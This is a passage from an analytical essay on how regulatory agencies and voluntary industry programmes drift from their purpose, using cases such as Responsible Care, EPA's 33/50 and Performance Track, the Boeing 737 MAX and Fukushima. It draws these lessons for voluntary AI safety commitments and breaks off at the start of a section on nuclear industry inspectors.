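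The legislature is in a weaker position too. A president who can set the level by order will already have set it where he wants it, so he has no reason to sign a bill that changes it unless he hopes to bind his successor. The president can also lower the level more easily than he can raise it. If he wanted 9, he could tell the overseer to ask for 9, but the companies could leave. The White House task force that follows up on the Accord is in roughly this situation.

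### What happens to the work that nobody counts

An agency can also drift when everyone agrees on its goal, if a manager measures only part of it. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) illustrates this with the dispute over paying American teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drop curiosity, creative thinking and good writing in favour of whatever was on the test. In the paper's model, a worker divides limited attention among several tasks, and giving more attention to one makes it harder to attend to the others. Rewarding the measured task therefore discourages work on the unmeasured ones.

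A hypothetical inspector is happy to work 40 hours a week for a flat salary. She can run standard tests, which her director can count, or look for dangers that no standard test covers, which her director can't. Both matter, so we can model the value of her week as the hours she spends on one multiplied by the hours she spends on the other. If the director asks for an even split, she spends 20 hours on each and the value is 400. Then the director introduces a bonus for each completed test. Every hour she spends looking for other dangers now costs her an hour's bonus, so she works 45 hours and spends all of them on tests. The director sees that testing has more than doubled, but the value of the inspector's week has fallen to 45 × 0 = 0.

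Holmstrom and Milgrom proved a general version of this. If the unmeasured task is essential and the worker doesn't mind how their hours are split between tasks, a flat wage works better than even a small bonus for the measured task. The result assumes that people will do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus, which seems true of most professionals. It can fail if the two tasks support each other, since a reward for one may then encourage both. When the tasks can be separated, it is better in the model to give the measurable ones to one person and the unmeasurable ones to another.

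Public agencies rarely pay by the piece, but promotion, budgets and a minister's praise can also reward the amount of work done. NIST's figure of more than 40 completed evaluations at CAISI is a count of output. It is evidence that the centre was busy, but it doesn't measure how thorough each evaluation was.

From 2001 the government published a yearly star rating for each health service organisation in England, based on about 50 targets, of which a few key ones counted most. Managers with poor ratings risked public shaming and dismissal. Bevan and Hood (2006) collected the results in *What's Measured Is What Matters*. The share of emergency patients who spent more than four hours in the department fell from 23 per cent in 2002 to 5.3 per cent by the spring of 2004. In March 2003 almost no patient in England had been waiting over a year for a planned admission, according to official figures.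 Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, which had no star ratings, reported that 10, 16 and 22 per cent of waiting patients had waited that long.

Some of the reported improvement was not real. Inspectors found signs that a third of ambulance services had "corrected" their response times, including a suspiciously large number of calls recorded just inside the eight-minute target. Some hospitals kept patients in ambulances outside until staff were sure of seeing them within four hours. Others put trolleys in hallways and classified them as beds. In 2004–05, official figures put the share of emergency patients seen within four hours at 96 per cent, but only 77 per cent of patients in a survey recalled being seen in that time.

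The worst case was an eye department that met its target for new patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which no target covered. At least 25 people lost their sight over two years. Follow-up appointments are easy to count, but nobody had asked for the number. This suggests that an agency's failure to measure what it could may do as much damage as its inability to measure the rest.

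Bevan and Hood could not tell how much of the gain was real, because nobody had audited the figures systematically, and the people best placed to check them also wanted them to look good. Spot checks found deliberate misreporting of waiting lists at only 3 of 41 hospital trusts, probably too little to explain the whole gap between England and its neighbours. In an account of Bevan's research, LSE, his own university, quotes Nicholas Timmins as having "no doubt" that the targets had worked and that waiting times fell "sharply and steadily". The targets shortened the waits, partly to the detriment of patients they did not cover.

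### The rule stays and the programme changes

Political scientists also classify these changes by what happens to the written rules. *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State* (Hacker, 2004) describes programmes that shrink because their rules stay the same while circumstances change. Hacker called this drift, and others call it policy drift, which distinguishes it from the broader idea of goal drift. The American federal minimum wage is an example. Congress raised it to 7.25 dollars an hour in 2009 and did not link it to prices. By 2025 prices had risen by about half, so the same wage bought about a third less, without opponents of the minimum wage having to win a vote.

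Mahoney and Thelen (2010), in *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change*, list drift alongside other kinds of slow change, including conversion and layering. In conversion, the rules stay the same but people use them for a new purpose. The Netherlands introduced generous disability insurance in 1967. When Dutch industry began shedding workers in the 1970s, employers and unions found that the insurance offered older employees a better exit than unemployment benefit did, and doctors cooperated. By 1990, close to 900,000 of the country's 15 million people were drawing it. In layering, lawmakers add new rules without changing the old ones. Medicare, the American health insurance for older people, began in 1965 as a public plan. Congress later let private insurers offer subsidised alternatives, and by 2023 more than half of those eligible for both the public plan and a private one had chosen a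 private plan.

In Mahoney and Thelen's account, the type of change depends on how easily opponents can block a formal change and how much freedom officials have in applying the rule. If opponents can block a change, they expected drift where officials have freedom and a new layer of rules where officials have little. They expected conversion where nobody can block a change and officials have freedom. A voluntary AI commitment that only the president's staff interpret seems to fit conversion best. Because its text may never change, anyone worried about it would need to watch what officials use it for. Drift is also possible, since a promise to run particular tests would lose its value as models outgrew them, even if every company fully complied.

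A serious objection to treating all this as failure is that a good agency often should adapt. Balchen's trouble was that officials would not adapt, and a legislature that could foresee every case would hardly need an agency. In a deadlocked government, the agency may be the only body able to keep an old law useful. On the earlier scale of strictness, better models might make the legally required tests so easy that a programme designed for 6 now delivers 3. The legislature and the president might take years to agree on a new law, and on the numbers above that law would be no stricter than 5. If the agency reads its mandate more broadly and writes harder tests, it departs from established practice to get back to 6. That counts as drift if we compare the agency's conduct with last year's, but not if we compare the results with the original purpose.

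An agency moving towards its own preference will still describe what it is doing in the same words. The legislature's decision to let the change stand after learning of it offers little reassurance, because legislators who strongly opposed the change might have known that any bill to reverse it would certainly be vetoed.

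## Did earlier voluntary programmes deliver what they promised?

A firm can leave a voluntary programme it dislikes, whereas it has to obey a law or persuade someone to change it. When a firm leaves, the agency loses whatever it was doing as a member.

Suppose an agency must choose one standard of strictness for a programme with five possible members. The firms will quit once the standard exceeds 1, 3, 6, 7 and 8 respectively. If the programme's total effect is its strictness times its membership, the choices worth considering are these:

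| Standard | Members | Total effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 4 | 12 |
| 6 | 3 | 18 |
| 7 | 2 | 14 |
| 8 | 1 | 8 |

The best standard is 6, although two of the five firms would leave. But members are easy to count, and an agency whose minister judges it by membership will choose a standard of 1, which keeps all five firms but achieves less than a third of the possible effect. No firm has to lobby for this, because the agency only has to guess which firms would leave under a stricter standard.

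An outside threat can help. Suppose the firms expect a law if the programme fails, so each will accept a standard 2 points higher than before. The best standard is now 8, with three members and an effect of 24. Even the agency that cares only about membership can set the standard at 3 and achieve an effect of 15.

These figures overstate the programme's effect because they include everything its members do. Firms that accept a standard of 6 were probably behaving well already. If the three members would have reached 2, 5 and 6 on their own, the programme has added 4 + 1 + 0 = 5, rather than 18. An evaluator has to estimate what members would have done anyway, usually from similar firms that stayed out or from the members' own earlier record, and most disputes about voluntary programmes are about that estimate.

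Voluntary programmes that were harder to join tended to have fewer members. *Performance Track's Postmortem* (Coglianese and Nash, 2014) compared three programmes run by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). 33/50 asked companies only for a letter promising to reduce toxic releases, and nearly 1,300 joined. Performance Track had a 29-page application form and ended with about 550 member facilities. Project XL offered exemptions from regulations in return for better results, but the chip maker Intel needed 100 meetings to negotiate its agreement, and the programme had only about 50 participants. Across a wider group of 29 EPA programmes, in a comparison that draws on Coglianese and Nash's earlier chapter *Government Clubs*, membership fell only slightly as entry became harder. The programmes differed in many other ways, and 29 are too few to separate the causes.

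An agency can't easily solve the problem by offering bigger rewards. Coglianese and Nash found that programmes with generous benefits had fewer members, because officials who reward companies expect criticism from Congress and campaigners, and so set stricter entry requirements.

### The chemical industry polices itself

Responsible Care is a useful comparison, although a trade body, not the government, ran it. The Chemical Manufacturers Association started it in 1989, five years after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent. Nash observes that trade associations impose environmental codes in industries that the public considers unsafe or untrustworthy.

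Every member of the association had to adopt six codes containing over 100 management practices. The codes required companies to follow certain procedures but let them set their own targets. A company could in principle meet the duty to keep reducing waste by using less office paper. Each company assessed itself every year and submitted the result, signed by its chief executive. No outsider had to check the result, and by 2000 the association had not expelled any member for falling short.

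King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme, worked. They used data on 3,606 chemical facilities from 1987 to 1996, taken from the Toxics Release Inventory, a public register of emissions that American factories must report. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each facility with others of its size in the same branch of the industry. Companies that joined the programme tended to be dirtier than their peers to begin with, and afterwards they improved more slowly than companies that stayed out.

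The second finding is weaker than it sounds. When King and Lenox compared each company with itself over time, which removes fixed differences between members and non-members, the gap was no longer statistically significant. That test relies on companies that joined or left during the period, and there were few of them. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would make them look dirtier. The study is best read as finding no sign of benefit and some sign of harm. The whole industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the same period, so an association that reported only its members' progress could have presented the programme as a great success.

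Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, gives three reasons to expect this result. Under adverse selection, poor performers join because membership makes them look like good ones. Under moral hazard, members relax their efforts after joining because nobody is checking. Companies can also free-ride on the industry's better reputation.

Later studies found mixed results. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) found that members' plants had toxicity-weighted air pollution about 16 per cent higher than comparable plants. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), by the same researchers, found that membership reduced accidents by roughly two thirds. A scheme without penalties could plausibly work better on accidents, because an explosion destroys the company's own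 plant, while routine emissions mostly harm the neighbours. Neither study could assign companies to the scheme at random.

The association did respond to criticism. By 2002 it had replaced the codes with a new management system and added a security programme that outsiders had to verify, according to the industry's reply in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King writes that, according to a federal report, his research with Lenox directly helped improve the scheme. If so, Responsible Care improved more because of an unfavourable evaluation than because of a decade of self-assessment.

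### Did 33/50 cut pollution?

In 1991 the EPA launched the 33/50 programme, which asked companies to cut releases of 17 toxic chemicals by 33 per cent by the end of 1992 and by 50 per cent by 1995. The agency reported that industry had reached the second target a year early.

This is less impressive than it looks, because the EPA measured from 1988 and so gave companies credit for three years of reductions made before the programme existed. The agency also did not check whether individual companies kept their promises. It sent a certificate of appreciation to every company that wrote in, although up to 40 per cent of them sent letters containing no reduction it could quantify.

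Researchers who looked for an effect have disagreed:

- Khanna and Damon (1999), in *EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program*, compared chemical companies that joined with others that did not, from 1991 to 1993. After a correction for the kinds of company that choose to join, they found that the programme had significantly reduced releases. The period was short, and any such correction depends on assumptions about why companies joined.
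- Innes and Sam (2008), in *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law*, also found a reduction. They found that inspectors later went easier on participants, which may be part of what the companies were hoping for.
- Gamper-Rabindran (2006), in *Did the EPA's voluntary industrial toxics program reduce emissions?*, left out two ozone-depleting chemicals that companies had to phase out by law anyway. Participants in several industries, chemicals among them, then showed no greater reduction than non-participants.
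- Vidovic and Khanna (2007; a different Khanna), in *Can voluntary pollution prevention programs fulfill their promises?*, followed releases to 1995 and attributed the fall to a trend that had begun before the programme.

The two sceptical studies address specific faults in the favourable case, both of which would make the programme look better than it was. The headline figure therefore almost certainly overstates what 33/50 achieved, though the studies don't show that it achieved nothing. All four studies also rely on emissions that companies reported themselves.

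*Reality Check* (Morgenstern and Pizer, 2007) collects evaluations of voluntary programmes from the United States, Europe and Japan. Its contributors compared participants with non-participants where they could, and with forecasts where they couldn't. Most of the energy programmes that had an effect improved outcomes by a few per cent, and none of the case studies found convincing evidence of dramatic improvement. The programmes differed so much in design that an average is a poor guide to any one of them. Still, the evaluations give governments little reason to rely on voluntary programmes for a large change in behaviour.

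### The EPA's club for top performers

Performance Track ran from 2000 to 2009 and was meant to recognise the best facilities in the country. Members promised improvements beyond what the law required, and in return they received publicity, fewer routine inspections and less paperwork.

The EPA never had a way to tell which facilities were best. It accepted 783 of 1,044 applications without first visiting the applicants or comparing them with other facilities in their industries. Applicants chose their own goals, which had to be "significant", a term the agency did not define.

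In 2007 the EPA's inspector general, an internal watchdog, made a rough comparison between a random sample of members and their industries, which Coglianese and Nash report. Of 27 members with data on toxic releases, 22 did better than their industry's average, as did 22 of 35 on compliance with the law. Only two of 30 had met all their commitments. The EPA took the comparison as confirmation that members led their peers. But being above average is much easier than being among the best, and more than a third of the sample had a worse compliance record than average.

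Coglianese and Nash went further, interviewing managers at five member facilities and five similar ones that had never applied, and surveying 3,947 facilities in four industries. Members were more interested in government recognition and in dealing with the local community, but there was little evidence that they performed better. In a shorter article for The Regulatory Review, *Are Voluntary Environmental Programs the Answer?*, they conclude that the programme "never achieved any demonstrable success". It may still have had some success, since the EPA had not collected the data that could have shown it, and five pairs of facilities are too few to rule it out.

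The programme's goal changed several times, and the record is fairly clear about who changed it. The original design had an entry level and a more demanding Stewardship Track above it. EPA officials dropped the upper tier within a couple of years, so the entry level became the whole programme and every member counted as a top performer. The officials were busy and unsure what to require of upper-tier members, and some worried that a higher tier would imply that existing members were not really at the top.

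The next change came after the inspector general's criticism in 2007, when the EPA's leadership began describing many of the missed commitments as "stretch goals" that nobody could reasonably expect members to meet in full. It also pointed out that members had met over half of the individual promises. The "stretch goals" description had some basis, because the EPA had told members from early on that it did not expect them to achieve every goal within three years. But it had presented the same commitments to the public as evidence of excellence.

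Bureaucratic drift explains the change in the programme's goals better than capture by its members does. Officials had a flagship programme to defend, and each restatement of its goals made it easier to defend. Members did have the opportunity to capture it. They formed an association that held a yearly conference with the EPA, and in surveys they asked for more benefits and less paperwork. But when the agency proposed larger benefits in 2005, environmental groups objected, and it granted very little. The EPA had also tightened one rule in 2004, requiring applicants to have their environmental management systems independently audited, after inspectors found poor systems at 15 of the 24 members they visited in 2003.

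The end of Performance Track was a fairly open example of political redirection. In December 2008 Lisa Jackson called it "just one of those window-dressing programs that has little value". She became head of the EPA the next month and announced in March that she was ending the programme. The agency published a formal notice in May.

### England's pledges on food and alcohol

The Public Health Responsibility Deal began in March 2011, when the health secretary, Andrew Lansley, invited companies to sign pledges on food, alcohol, exercise and health at work. He hoped partnership would bring results faster than legislation. Groups of officials, companies, trade bodies and health organisations drew up the pledges.

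The government-funded study *Has a public–private partnership resulted in action on healthier diets in England?* (Knai, Petticrew and colleagues, 2015) examined the food pledges in the Public Health Responsibility Deal. It used signatories' plans and progress reports to judge whether the Deal could have prompted each action. Most of the actions seemed to have been under way or planned already. The pledges also favoured giving people information over measures with better evidence behind them, such as higher prices or limits on marketing. The study's findings are weaker because it inferred motives from companies' own, often vague, accounts and had no comparison group of similar companies outside the Deal.

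In *Quantifying the impact of the Public Health Responsibility Deal on salt intake*, Laverty and colleagues (2019) compared trends in England before and after the Deal began. The average man's daily salt intake fell by 0.20 grams a year from 2003 to 2010, but by only 0.11 grams a year under the Deal. The decline among women slowed too. Food makers may have made the easiest cuts first, in which case some slowing would have happened anyway, and the study had no comparison population unaffected by the Deal to test this. The earlier programme was also voluntary. The main difference was that the Food Standards Agency, a body at arm's length from ministers, had set targets for dozens of kinds of food and tracked progress towards them.

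Alcohol is the clearest case of a restated goal. In 2011 companies promised to foster a culture of responsible drinking, so that more people would keep within official guidelines. A year later the headline goal was to take a billion units of alcohol off the market by the end of 2015, mostly by selling weaker drinks. This was easier to count, but it did not measure who was drinking less or whether they had been drinking dangerously. In 2014 the health department announced that the industry had already passed the target. Holmes, Angus and Meier (2015) replied in *UK alcohol industry's "billion units pledge"* that the evaluation was flawed and could not support the claim that the pledge had caused the fall in units.

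By then many of the groups most likely to object had refused to join or had left. Six health organisations, including the British Medical Association and the Royal College of Physicians, refused to sign the alcohol pledges at the start. Others, such as the Faculty of Public Health, left in 2013 after the government shelved a minimum price for alcohol, while companies stayed. This is consistent with capture, but ministers had chosen to include industry before any pledge existed, and in 2010 they had taken nutrition policy in England away from the Food Standards Agency. Political redirection explains the start of the Deal at least as well as capture does. Showing capture would require evidence that companies had secured those decisions, or that they wrote the later alcohol goal over officials' objections. The Deal faded away after the 2015 election.

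### When voluntary promises work

The best favourable evidence comes from facilities that were already subject to legal enforcement. *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) examines American facilities covered by the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. Some had told the EPA that they were auditing themselves and would report their own violations. These facilities were more likely to follow through with better compliance if inspectors kept a close watch on them and their competitors, and less likely if they had a poor record or had made the promise under an explicit threat of punishment. Facilities chose whether to make the promise, so hidden differences between them may explain part of the result.

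This seems to conflict with the idea that a voluntary programme needs a threat behind it. I think both can be true if we distinguish general surveillance from a threat aimed at one firm. Knowing that inspectors may visit gives a firm an ongoing reason to keep its promise. If it promised only to get out of trouble, it has little reason to continue once the trouble has passed.

King and Lenox point to the American nuclear industry's safety institute as a success. The institute sent inspectors to its members' plants and twice passed its findings to the government regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. It also had few members, and regulation limited competition among them, so a careful operator did not lose business to a careless one.

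These cases suggest several conditions for success, but only roughly, because no study varied the conditions one at a time. AI commitments meet them unevenly.

Members of a voluntary programme should have reason to expect something worse if it fails. The EU's Code of Practice meets this condition best, because a developer that declines to sign still has duties under the AI Act. The White House and Seoul commitments have no such law behind them, and in the United States the threat is a bill that Congress may never pass.

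Outsiders who understand the technology should check the results. The American and British testing centres have much of the necessary skill, but they depend on companies for access. The Accord requires an outside auditor or evaluator, which is more than Responsible Care had in its first decade, although the auditor reports to the company's board.

There should also be a common measure that covers non-members. Nobody could have tested Responsible Care or 33/50 without the Toxics Release Inventory, which the law imposed on everyone. AI has no equivalent register of comparable results. Under the Seoul commitments each company sets its own risk thresholds, much as chemical companies set their own targets, so even a diligent evaluator would struggle to say which signatories were doing well. (Whether they have kept their pledges is a separate question, with its own evidence.)

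A poor performer should have something to lose. Neither the Seoul text nor the Accord sets out a procedure for expelling a signatory.

King adds that successful programmes have a forum in which members can revise the rules. The Accord easily satisfies this condition, since its signatories are to meet regularly and set standards. Six signatories should also find it easier to watch one another than 1,300 companies would. But they compete far harder than nuclear utilities did, and a company that delays a model to keep a promise may lose customers to one that doesn't.

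## How did safety regulators come to neglect their purpose?

The agencies that approved the Boeing 737 MAX, policed drilling in the Gulf of Mexico, supervised the bank Washington Mutual and inspected the Fukushima reactors could each refuse permission or order a halt. They could not blame a lack of powers, as the overseer of a voluntary programme can. After each disaster, an official inquiry concluded that the agency had neglected its job.

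The explanation for an agency's neglect depends partly on how much it knew beforehand. If it knew little, investigators have to explain why nobody told it. If it knew of the danger and did nothing, a staff shortage is a much weaker explanation and capture a more likely one.

### Boeing's employees check Boeing's aircraft

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve an airliner's design before an American airline can fly it. For more than 50 years it has used delegated certification, which lets a company's own employees carry out checks on the regulator's behalf. Other countries do the same, because a manufacturer's engineers know its aircraft better than officials can. In 2005 the FAA set up a programme that gave companies more of this authority and the agency less say over which employees used it. It planned for companies to check familiar, low-risk designs while FAA engineers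 concentrated on new or critical ones.

According to the House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the FAA delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks to Boeing in 2013. By November 2016, four months before it approved the MAX, it had delegated 79 of 91. A 2019 review found that the FAA office overseeing Boeing had 45 staff, only six of them senior engineers. About 1,500 Boeing employees were acting on the FAA's behalf.

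The Boeing 737 MAX had new software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots and relied on a single sensor. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly in a simulator, and found the result catastrophic. Federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. In June 2013 Boeing employees agreed to present MCAS as an addition to an older system, because calling it new might bring "a greater certification and training impact". In March 2016 Boeing's managers gave MCAS more power to move the tail at low speed. Hours later the company asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not learn of the redesign until after the first crash. Faulty sensor readings set off MCAS on two MAX flights, which crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing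 346 people on board.

The FAA's representatives inside Boeing knew much of this. One of them accepted the plan to present MCAS as an addition. Four knew about the simulator result, and the committee's staff found no evidence that any of them had told the FAA. The rules often did not require them to. They may also have been afraid, since 39 per cent of the representatives who answered an internal Boeing survey in 2016 reported undue pressure. In Laffont and Tirole's model an agency hides bad news from Congress, whereas here the news never reached the agency, even though people with a formal duty to represent it knew the facts.

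The committee's staff called the result regulatory capture. Their best evidence is that even when the FAA had the facts, its managers overruled the agency's own specialists and sided with Boeing over rudder cables on the MAX and lightning protection on the 787. In a survey of FAA staff, 56 per cent of those in the certification service thought there was too much outside influence and that it was affecting safety, though this measures opinion. Democratic staff wrote the report, and Republicans on the committee called it partisan, as noted in Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*.

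*Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, a report by the Department of Transportation's inspector general, gave a less damning account. It found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that this process had let the FAA approve the aircraft without fully understanding Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS. The inspector general's office had found in 2015 that the FAA's checks on delegated work often turned up paperwork errors and missed more serious risks, which looks like goal displacement.

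Congress also contributed by passing a 2012 law that required the FAA to work with industry on its certification process. The agency then formed an advisory committee, co-chaired by representatives of the FAA and Boeing, and drew on its recommendations when it expanded delegation. Industry could therefore influence the FAA openly, through a process that elected politicians had requested. There is strong evidence that Boeing concealed important facts, but weaker evidence that capture explains the approval of the MAX, because the FAA had not understood the danger and so could hardly have ignored it to favour Boeing.

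In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which made companies disclose more about critical systems and gave the FAA more say over the company representatives who act on its behalf. Two months later the DOT Office of Inspector General still found it unclear whether the FAA could identify future high-risk problems at Boeing. Insurance Journal's article on the audit, *Federal Aviation Safety Oversight Remains Weak, Vulnerable, Says Watchdog* (2021), mentions the agency's continuing shortage of engineers. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new MAX in flight. Federal investigators mainly blamed Boeing's management of its factory but listed the FAA's ineffective surveillance as a contributing cause. The FAA had taken back the final sign-off on each new MAX in 2019, and in September 2025 it began returning part of that job to Boeing.

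### Leasing the seabed and policing the drillers

James Watt, President Reagan's interior secretary, created the Minerals Management Service in 1982. The agency was responsible for leasing the federal seabed to oil companies, collecting the government's share of the proceeds, and making sure that companies drilled safely. A 2008 lease auction that included the site of BP's Macondo well drew $3.7 billion in winning bids.

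According to the Oil Spill Commission's *Final Report* (2011), the Minerals Management Service, which regulated offshore drilling, proposed in 1991 requiring every operator to write and follow a plan for managing its safety risks. The American Petroleum Institute, the industry's lobby, offered to write guidance instead, and the agency agreed to rely on voluntary adoption. Officials returned to the idea several times, but companies objected. Nearly 20 years after the first proposal, the agency still had no such rule.

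The regulator had also not kept up with deepwater drilling. Before a crew leaves a well, it can lower the pressure inside and watch for signs that oil or gas is getting in. Federal rules did not require this test or explain how to read the result. On 20 April 2010, the crew of the Deepwater Horizon rig ran the test at the Macondo well and misread the result. The explosion that evening killed 11 workers, and oil flowed into the Gulf of Mexico for 87 days.

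Bob Graham, a co-chair of the commission, blamed a conflict between safety and revenue that led to "revenue trumping safety", according to ENR's *Oil-Spill Panel Seeks Industry, Federal Actions*. He also described the regulators as outmatched and short of expertise. His account fits the rule's history, but the agency's structure complicates it. The staff who collected the money worked mainly in Colorado, while the engineers and inspectors worked in regional offices under a different manager. Inspectors had no revenue targets to meet, so if revenue came before safety, it was probably because of the priorities of the agency's directors and the politicians above them.

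Carrigan's *Reform in Real Time* describes a long shift in political and public opinion towards producing more oil and gas, which the spill interrupted only briefly. On this view, the agency was largely giving voters and politicians what they wanted. The Oil Spill Commission took a similar position, tracing the root of the problem to presidents and Congresses that had not given regulators enough money, expertise or independence from the companies. Investigators had also caught agency employees accepting gifts and trips from oil firms, but the most notorious cases are poor evidence about the blowout because they involved the Colorado office, which had no role in drilling safety. The industry's repeated success in keeping the safety rule voluntary is much better evidence of capture, although politicians' preference for production may have made that success easy.

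Interior Secretary Ken Salazar ordered the agency's break-up in May 2010. The Interior Department's *OCS Safety Oversight Board Report* records that revenue collection went to a new office in another part of the department. Leasing and safety were to go to separate bureaus. According to ENR, the commission's chairs thought the first version of the plan was inadequate because all the divisions still answered to one senior official.

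The Interior Department issued a compulsory version of the safety-plan rule within six months of the blowout, which suggests that lack of knowledge had never been the obstacle. But congressional auditors later found that the new safety bureau had not successfully carried out several reforms, partly because its leaders had made little effort to consult experienced regional staff, Petroleum News reported. President Trump's first administration then proposed loosening the well-control rule that followed the spill. *Dirty Drilling*, by the campaign group Oceana, quotes the bureau's estimate that the changes would save the industry about $824 million over ten years. Separating safety from revenue had removed one conflict of interest, but a new administration could still tell the safety bureau to weaken its rules.

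### Washington Mutual pays its supervisor

Congress founded the Office of Thrift Supervision in 1989, after hundreds of savings banks had failed, to keep the surviving ones sound. The office's funding came from fees paid by the banks it supervised. Washington Mutual, the largest, supplied 12 to 15 per cent of its revenue. A bank could also move to another regulator by changing its charter, and would then pay its fees there instead. The mortgage lender Countrywide did this in 2007, moving to the Office of Thrift Supervision, which gained its fees.

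The Office of Thrift Supervision knew about the problems at Washington Mutual. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2011), in *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, reported that the office's examiners had recorded more than 500 serious deficiencies at the bank between 2004 and 2008. The bank was lending to people without checking their incomes and selling many of the loans to investors. Examiners recorded this year after year, but their superiors accepted the bank's promises to improve. Until early 2008, the office kept the bank's overall grade at the second-best of five and took no formal action. When the federal deposit insurer wanted to send in its own examiners, the office restricted their access to the bank's records. Its director, John Reich, called the bank's chief executive "my largest constituent" in an email. Washington Mutual collapsed in September 2008 with about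 300 billion dollars in assets, the largest bank failure in American history.

The fees gave the office a motive. Reich's choice of word is revealing because a supervisor's constituents are supposed to be the public. Yet the Senate investigators could not show that any particular decision depended on the fees. Many supervisors at the time believed that a profitable bank was a safe one, and Washington Mutual reported profits until late 2007. The collapse of Silicon Valley Bank in 2023 also weakens the case against fees. The Federal Reserve found that its own supervisors had left 31 safety warnings open there, about three times the average for similar banks, even though it gets most of its income from its investments and did not need that bank's money. Supervisors may hesitate to act against a successful bank regardless of who pays them.

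In 2010, Congress passed a law abolishing the Office of Thrift Supervision, and most of its work moved to the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency the following year. This ended the competition between the two federal agencies for the same banks, but the Comptroller's office is also funded mainly by fees from banks.

### Promoting nuclear power and regulating it

A 1954 law gave the US Atomic Energy Commission two openly conflicting duties: to encourage a private nuclear industry and to protect the public from that industry's accidents. In 1965 the commission decided not to publish a new study of how much harm a reactor accident could do, and it released the papers only in 1973. Public hearings that began in 1972 revealed that some of its researchers doubted whether the emergency cooling systems in new reactors would work. The commission was defending a policy that Congress had given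 it, so bureaucratic drift and a divided mandate explain its conduct at least as well as capture does.

Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 and gave its safety work to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Four years after the new commission opened, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The presidential inquiry, chaired by the mathematician John Kemeny, found that some of the old commission's philosophy of promoting nuclear power still influenced the new regulator. Much of the staff had come from the old commission and presumably kept their habits. Congress and the president have since openly reversed part of the separation. In 2024 Congress told the regulator to rewrite its mission so that its work would not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear power, and in May 2025 a presidential order called for decisions on new reactors within 18 months.

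Japan kept its nuclear safety agency inside the economy ministry, which promoted nuclear power. On 11 March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant and cut off its electricity, and three reactors melted down. The Japanese parliament's Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission (2012) reported that the safety agency and the plant's owner, TEPCO, had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cause a total loss of power. The agency did not require TEPCO to protect the plant against such a tsunami.

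The best evidence of capture in any of these cases comes from an earlier episode, in which a separate government safety commission told the power companies that they need not prepare for a long loss of electricity, then asked them to write the justification. The inquiry concluded that the companies had come to dominate their regulators, partly because they knew far more about the technology. The companies had lobbied to postpone new rules or keep them voluntary, often because they feared that a new rule would help their opponents in court.

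Even if the regulators were captured, this may have caused only part of the disaster, or none of it. TEPCO's engineers calculated in 2008 that a tsunami of more than 15 metres was possible at the site, but the company did not give the safety agency this result until 7 March 2011, four days before the disaster. In 2022 Japan's Supreme Court held that the state was not liable to people who had fled their homes. The majority reasoned that sea walls built to the forecasts of the time would probably not have stopped the actual tsunami.

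Japan's reform was more thorough than the American one. In 2012 it created a Nuclear Regulation Authority outside the economy ministry, with a rule intended to stop the authority's officials from returning to jobs promoting nuclear power. In November 2024 the authority refused for the first time to let a reactor restart, because it could not rule out an active fault underneath. That decision was costly for the reactor's owner, so it is better evidence of independence than the authority's formal structure.

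### Drugs that the FDA approved just before a deadline

All of this evidence comes from individual disasters, whereas *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) draws on many decisions by one agency. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which in return has promised to decide on most applications within a fixed time, initially 12 months for an ordinary drug. Approvals then began to bunch in the last two months before the deadline.

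Carpenter and colleagues compared drugs approved in those two months with drugs approved at other times. The first group had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons and 4.4 times the odds of receiving a new warning of the most serious kind. But few drugs are withdrawn, so the estimates were imprecise. For withdrawals, the data were compatible with 1.3 to 27.8 times the odds.

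In a letter to the same journal later that year, FDA officials reported errors in the data set and argued that corrected figures did not support the conclusion. Carpenter and his co-authors made revisions but maintained that there was still a link. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), by Carpenter and three other researchers, again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline. The link is plausible but not settled. Hard cases may take the longest to review, and if so, part of the extra risk would come from the drugs themselves rather than from rushed reviews.

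If the link is real, no company had to ask for leniency on any particular drug. The target measured speed, and a missed deadline was sure to be noticed, while a rare side effect might take years to appear. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model describes the same trade-off. But the companies helped negotiate the deadlines, so the agency's goal displacement may have begun with those negotiations.

### Why the nuclear industry's own inspectors did better

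The most successful inspectorate in this group, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, is run by the industry it inspects. American utilities founded it in December 1979, nine months after the Three Mile Island accident. Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme, began in similar circumstances but showed little benefit in its first decade.

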